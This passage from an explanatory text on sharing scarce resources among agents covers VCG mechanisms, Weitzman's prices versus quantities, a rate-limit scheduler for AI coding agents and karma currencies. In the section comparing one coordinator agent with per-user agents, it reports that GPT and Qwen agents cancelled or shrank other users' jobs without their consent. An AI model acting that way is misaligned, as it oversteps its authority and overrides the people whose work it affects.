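The users pay less under VCG than under the capacity price, which charges 2 for every unit because the last unit costs the other user 2. Earlier units cost the other user less. The second user's VCG charge rises from 0.6 per unit at the start of its allocation to 2 at the end, and averages 1.03. The first user pays an average of 1.66 per unit, so the larger user gets the larger discount. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) describes such discounts as paying competitors with market power to behave efficiently.

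The discounts nearly vanish when every agent is small. With a hundred users of each type and a hundred times the capacity, the VCG payments are 5.99 and 13.95, almost the same as under the capacity price. In a large population, an operator therefore gains little from collecting reports if utilities are concave, but reports can help a great deal if they are not. For example, when two users each need 6 units, worth 12 to one and 9 to the other, VCG serves the first and charges it 9. Under the capacity price, demand keeps alternating between one user and two.

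### What the reports cost

The calculation is easy on a single link with concave utilities. With n users, the planner solves n + 1 allocation problems, one with all users and one leaving out each user in turn. The calculation becomes much harder when agents want combinations of separate items. Rothkopf notes that each agent may then have to report a value for every combination, which is over a million values for 20 items, and that finding the best allocation is NP-hard in general.

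*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* proves that essentially all reasonable approximations for combinatorial auctions remove the guarantee that reporting truthfully is a bidder's best strategy. A planner that uses an approximation to save time can therefore no longer rely on the reports it receives.

Learning agents may not even know their own utilities. A driver who has never taken the narrow road cannot report what it is worth. Rothkopf cites a model by Larson and Sandholm in which bidders must spend effort to estimate their values, and no reasonable strategy is best regardless of what the others do. Repeated auctions add another problem. In another of Rothkopf's examples, a buyer who needs one ton of sand by Wednesday can bid on Monday or Tuesday, and the best Monday bid depends on how much competition the buyer expects on Tuesday. The owner of an electric car who can charge tonight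 or tomorrow has the same problem.

Reporting honestly can also hurt an agent in its dealings outside the mechanism. Suppose a builder wins a contract by truthfully reporting a cost of $100 million when the next-best offer is $150 million. The builder's bank, suppliers and unions then know there is $50 million to bargain over. A seller can infer preferences from purchases, as described earlier, but this takes repeated observations, while a VCG report discloses them all at once.

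Finally, agents have to trust the operator, because each agent's bill depends on reports it can't see. A dishonest operator could tell the second user that the first user values every unit beyond its third at 2. The shares would still be 3 and 7, but the second user's bill would be 14 instead of 7.22. With a capacity price, an auditor who can measure the load can check the charge.

### Packages, false names and collusion

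Some weaknesses of VCG appear only when agents need items in combination. Ausubel and Milgrom describe an auction of two spectrum licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence, while two others would each pay $2 billion for a single licence. The two single-licence bidders win and pay nothing, because removing either one would not make the others better off.

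If those two bidders each valued a licence at only $0.5 billion, the first bidder should win. But if they both bid $2 billion, they still win for free. A single bidder could do the same by bidding under two names. A route that needs two network links at once is a similar package, so these tricks could work on a network.

They don't work when the items are substitutes for every agent, as units of capacity on the two-user link are. If the second user split itself into two users with utilities of 7 ln x each, its total bill would rise from 7.22 to 11.20. The original two users could still collude by each reporting a tenth of their true utility, which would leave the shares unchanged and cut their payments to 0.50 and 0.72. Either would then gain by secretly reporting its true utility.

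### When a wrong price is worse than a wrong limit

Even without reports, a planner can set a fixed limit on use instead of a price. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked which does less harm when the planner must choose before knowing the true costs and benefits.

On the earlier link, demand was 16 − 2p, so a price of 3 gave a load of 10. If demand unexpectedly rises to 20 − 2p, a fixed limit keeps the load at 10, while a fixed price of 3 lets it rise to 14. The marginal harm (the harm from one more unit of load) is 3 at a load of 10, and the table shows how the losses depend on how fast the marginal harm rises beyond that load.

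| Rise in marginal harm per unit of load | Best load | Loss with fixed limit | Loss with fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 3.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.0 | 10.8 | 0.80 | 12.80 |

The two are equally good when marginal harm rises as fast as the agents' marginal value falls, which is 0.5 per unit here. Let v be the rate at which marginal value falls, h the rate at which marginal harm rises, and σ² the variance of unexpected shifts in marginal value. For straight lines, Weitzman's result is

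average advantage of the price = σ² × (v − h) / (2v²).

For a street cable with a fuse, h is very large just above capacity, so a fixed limit is much safer. Greenhouse gases are near the other extreme, because they accumulate over many years and one year's excess adds little to the total. Newell and Pizer estimate in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that a price on these gases would bring several times the expected net benefit of a limit.

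Weitzman also found that prices do better when there are many agents with independent needs. A price shifts use towards the agents that value it most, and unexpected changes in individual agents' demand partly cancel out in the total. This advantage disappears if the agents' demand moves together, which is a risk when many of them run on the same language model.

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that the case for limits depends on the price staying fixed. A planner could instead charge a price that rises with the harm, as an externality toll does, or keep revising it. They add that a planner learns a good deal about agents' needs by watching how they respond to a price, and nothing by dictating their use. Weitzman himself says the comparison between prices and limits would be irrelevant if planners could adjust continually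 and agents responded instantly.

The capacity price is adjustable, but neither the price nor the agents react instantly. In the example, the clearing price rises from 3 to 5. With a price step of 0.05, the link is overloaded by 4 units in the first round, and the overload shrinks by a tenth each round, for a total of 40 units. In an emergency, the authorities can announce a higher tax as fast as a stricter limit, as Kaplow and Shavell argue, but agents may take many rounds to learn to respond to a new price. An operator who controls access can refuse the eleventh unit immediately. A price and an access limit can work together, as Ethereum's base fee and block limit do.

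Weitzman remarks that private companies almost never use prices to allocate resources internally, and that Ford and General Motors tried it and gave it up. Google's internal market for computer chips is a more recent exception.

### A scheduler for AI agents

Language model providers usually cap how many requests and tokens a customer can use per minute. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026, eleven coding agents running at once on a single account competed for this allowance, and three failed after using about 45,000 tokens each. According to the paper, all eleven would have succeeded if they had started five seconds apart.

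Their remedy is a program that sits between the agents and the provider and limits the number of simultaneous requests. Much like TCP, it raises the limit slowly while responses are fast and halves it after an error or when responses slow down. It also waits when the provider's allowance is nearly used up, repeats failed requests after a delay, gives each agent a token budget and can put urgent tasks first. It reacts to load, as a capacity price does, but it holds requests back itself instead of waiting for agents to change their behaviour.

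| Simulated test | Agents that failed without scheduler | Agents that failed with scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 0% | 0% |
| 10 agents | 100% | 10% |
| 20 agents | 100% | 10% |
| 50 agents | 100% | 0% |
| 11 agents, random errors | 73% | 18% |
| 20 agents, random errors and a tighter limit | 100% | 10% |

The simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, which makes the results without the scheduler look especially bad. On two real local servers, ten agents all succeeded with or without the scheduler.

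Repeating failed requests accounts for much of the gain. In the test with eleven agents, 64% failed when the scheduler did everything except repeat requests. When it only limited simultaneous requests, 82% failed, slightly more than with no scheduler. With the complete scheduler, no agents failed in this series but two failed in the main comparison, so a difference of one or two agents means little.

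The design suits a single owner who runs all the agents. If the agents belonged to rival owners, each owner would have a reason to mark its own tasks as critical, and the scheduler imposes no charge to discourage this.

### One agent for everyone

Instead of scheduling many agents, a system can have a single agent serve all the users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such a coordinator with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one task, 4 to 16 researchers each wanted to run a queue of jobs overnight, but their shared token budget was too small for all the jobs. In one scenario, the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. Scores for this task and for a task about merging code before a deadline are percentages of the best achievable value. Scores for a task about clinic appointments show how often an urgent patient got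 an appointment in time and the patient who gave up the slot also got a new one.

| Task | Model | One agent for all users | One agent per user, able to exchange messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Shared token budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
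| Clinic, details spread over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic, details spread over several calls | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

In the token task, teams that couldn't exchange messages did far worse still, at 7% for Opus and 2% for Sonnet. The share of Sonnet agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

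Separate agents did not always do worse than a coordinator. In the code-merging task, teams reached 97% when all the agents knew the order of priority and a team leader told them which change to drop. Clinic teams given better instructions succeeded in 95% of cases using Opus and 92% using Sonnet, compared with 84% and 74% for the coordinators across all clinic scenarios. The teams had mainly lacked a shared ranking of the work and a rule for acting on it.

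A price could supply part of that ranking, because an agent whose job is worth less than the price would drop it. A price would do little for agents that never act. Paliskara and colleagues did not test prices, and the users in their study described their priorities honestly. Rival users would exaggerate their priorities to a coordinator, as they would to any planner that asks for preferences without charging for the answers.

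A central party can also help without allocating anything, as Ezaki and colleagues did by giving the agents in the two-server experiment different random numbers.

### Need and ability to pay

A price measures what agents are willing to pay, which depends on their wealth as well as their need. Rothkopf advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could raise only $65 million. The seller saw the bidding stop at $65 million and could not have known that the licence was worth more to this bidder.

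On the two-user link, the second user buys more than twice as much capacity as the first at any price, either because it needs more or because it just has more money. If the users' needs were equal, equal shares would do the most good, but the capacity price would still lead to shares of 3 and 7. A VCG mechanism would produce the same split because it also measures utility in money. The load on the link is the same whether the second user has more need or more money, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

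Weitzman notes that some people consider prices fair because a uniform price treats everyone alike, while others consider limits fair because a limit can share a scarce good equally. Returning the revenue equally to the users combines the two ideas. The two users pay 20 in total, so each gets 10 back. The first user ends up with 3 units and a net gain of 4 in money, and the second with 7 units and a net payment of 4. This is the same as giving each user 5 units and letting the first sell 2 of them to the second at the clearing price.

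Both users are better off than with equal shares and no trade, the first by 0.94 and the second by 0.71. Neither can end up worse off, because at any clearing price each could use 5 units and get back exactly what it pays. The argument assumes that users ignore their own effect on the price and the refund, but large users have reasons to take that effect into account.

A refund can compensate people in money without giving them the scarce resource. In the earlier example, an hour was worth 3 to a fifth of the drivers and 0.5 to the rest, and the toll with the lowest total cost in money was 0.60. With that toll and an equal refund of 0.12 per driver, the cost in money falls from 3 to 1.08 for each driver in the first group and from 0.5 to 0.38 for each of the others. The first group's trip takes 12 minutes instead of an hour, but everyone else still spends an hour on the road.

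### Currencies that money cannot buy

With an artificial currency, access does not depend on wealth. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) mentions two examples: the karma scheme that Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019 and the artificial-currency charges that Pedroso and colleagues studied in 2024. In a simple karma scheme, all agents start with the same number of points and cannot buy more. When two agents want the same slot, each bids points. The higher bidder gets the slot and gives the points it bid to the other agent, which can use them later.

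Suppose two agents compete for one slot every day. Each agent values the slot at 1 on an ordinary day and 5 on an urgent day, and has an urgent day one time in five, independently of the other. Assigning the slot by coin toss yields an average value of 1.8 per day. Serving an agent with an urgent day whenever there is one yields 2.44. Karma can come close to this if agents save their points for urgent days, and over time each agent still gets about half the slots.

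Karma helps agents choose when to use the resource, but it does not account for lasting differences in need. On the two-user link, each user's need is the same in every round. If both users had equal incomes in points and nothing else to spend them on, each would spend its whole income every round and get 5 units. Total utility would be 32.19, the same as with equal shares.

The scheme also has to prevent agents from selling points for money, which would again give wealthier agents an advantage, and from opening new accounts to collect starting balances. Agents also need some foresight, because a learner that looks only at immediate payoffs has no reason to save points for an urgent day.

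### Agents that learn at different speeds

Agents with equal incomes who face equal prices can still differ in how well they use them. Michailidis and colleagues simulated 200 commuters on roads without tolls, who learned their routes by Q-learning over 10,000 rounds, with 40 repetitions. Half started from one place and half from another. The average learning rate was 0.2, and in the most unequal case one group learned five times as fast as the other.

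The first network was a version of Braess's paradox with two starting points, where a new link raises the equilibrium travel time per commuter from 1.5 to 2. When both groups learned equally fast, neither had a lasting advantage. When one group learned faster, it had shorter trips until the end of the simulation. Total travel time was about the same in both cases, so an operator who tracked only the total would have missed the inequality.

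The second network was a simplified Amsterdam metro. The table shows what the equilibrium predicts for three stages of its expansion.

| Network | Average cost per commuter | Extra cost for commuters from the west |
|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 48.5 | 27.0 |
| With the North–South line | 36.7 | 13.8 |
| With a proposed western link | 33.2 | 4.5 |

At equilibrium, each expansion lowers the total cost of travel and makes travel more equal. The learners did not always reach this equilibrium. With the North–South line, when the eastern group learned faster, western commuters had longer trips than at equilibrium. With the proposed link, unequal learning speeds sometimes also kept the total cost above its equilibrium level.

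A changing price could create a similar advantage, because fast learners can move to a cheap resource before others notice it and leave before its price peaks. Michailidis and colleagues suggest giving slower groups better information and phasing in changes, though they tested neither. Software agents may widen the gap if some people can afford much better ones. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) call such disparities "agentic inequality" and treat them as a question of distributive justice.

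### When agents join or leave

Suppose a third user with a utility of 10 ln x joins the two-user link. At the old price of 2, the newcomer takes 5 units, so the load jumps to 15. With a price step of 0.05, the capacity price reaches its new level of 3 only after a total of 20 units of overload. A planner who controls access can avoid the overload but needs to know what the newcomer wants. A VCG mechanism needs only one new report, but the planner has to recalculate everyone's share and bill. In a karma scheme, the newcomer needs a starting balance. A balance of zero makes the newcomer wait behind everyone else, while a generous one gives existing agents a reason to leave and return under new names.

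| | Capacity price | Externality toll | Central planner or scheduler | VCG mechanism | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Load and capacity | Load and slope of the delay function | All utilities, or a simple rule such as equal shares | A full utility report from every agent | Bids, balances and capacity |
| Speed | Many rounds after a change in demand | Many rounds after a change in demand | Immediate, if the information is current | One round of reports, but slow to compute for combinations | Immediate allocation, but agents must learn when to save |
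| Hard limits | Kept on average, with overload in some rounds | No guarantee | Kept in every round, if the planner controls access | Kept in every round, if the planner controls access | Kept in every round, if bids decide access |
| Efficiency | Highest total utility with concave utilities and price-taking agents | Lowest total cost, if tolls settle and agents value time equally | Depends on the planner's information | Highest total utility, if reports are truthful | Good at timing, but ignores lasting differences in need |
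| Resistance to manipulation | Large agents can hold back to lower the price | Groups can hold back to lower the toll | Agents can exaggerate their needs | Lying alone doesn't pay in a single round, but collusion, false names and a dishonest operator are risks | Agents can open extra accounts or sell points |
| Fairness | Same price for all, but favours the rich unless refunds offset it | Same as for the capacity price | Depends on the planner's rule | Favours the rich, and large users may pay less per unit | Equal incomes, whatever an agent's wealth |
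| Agents joining or leaving | Same rule, with temporary overload and a smaller safe step as demand grows | Same rule, but tolls must readjust | New allocation each time | New report and new bills for everyone | Newcomers need a starting balance |
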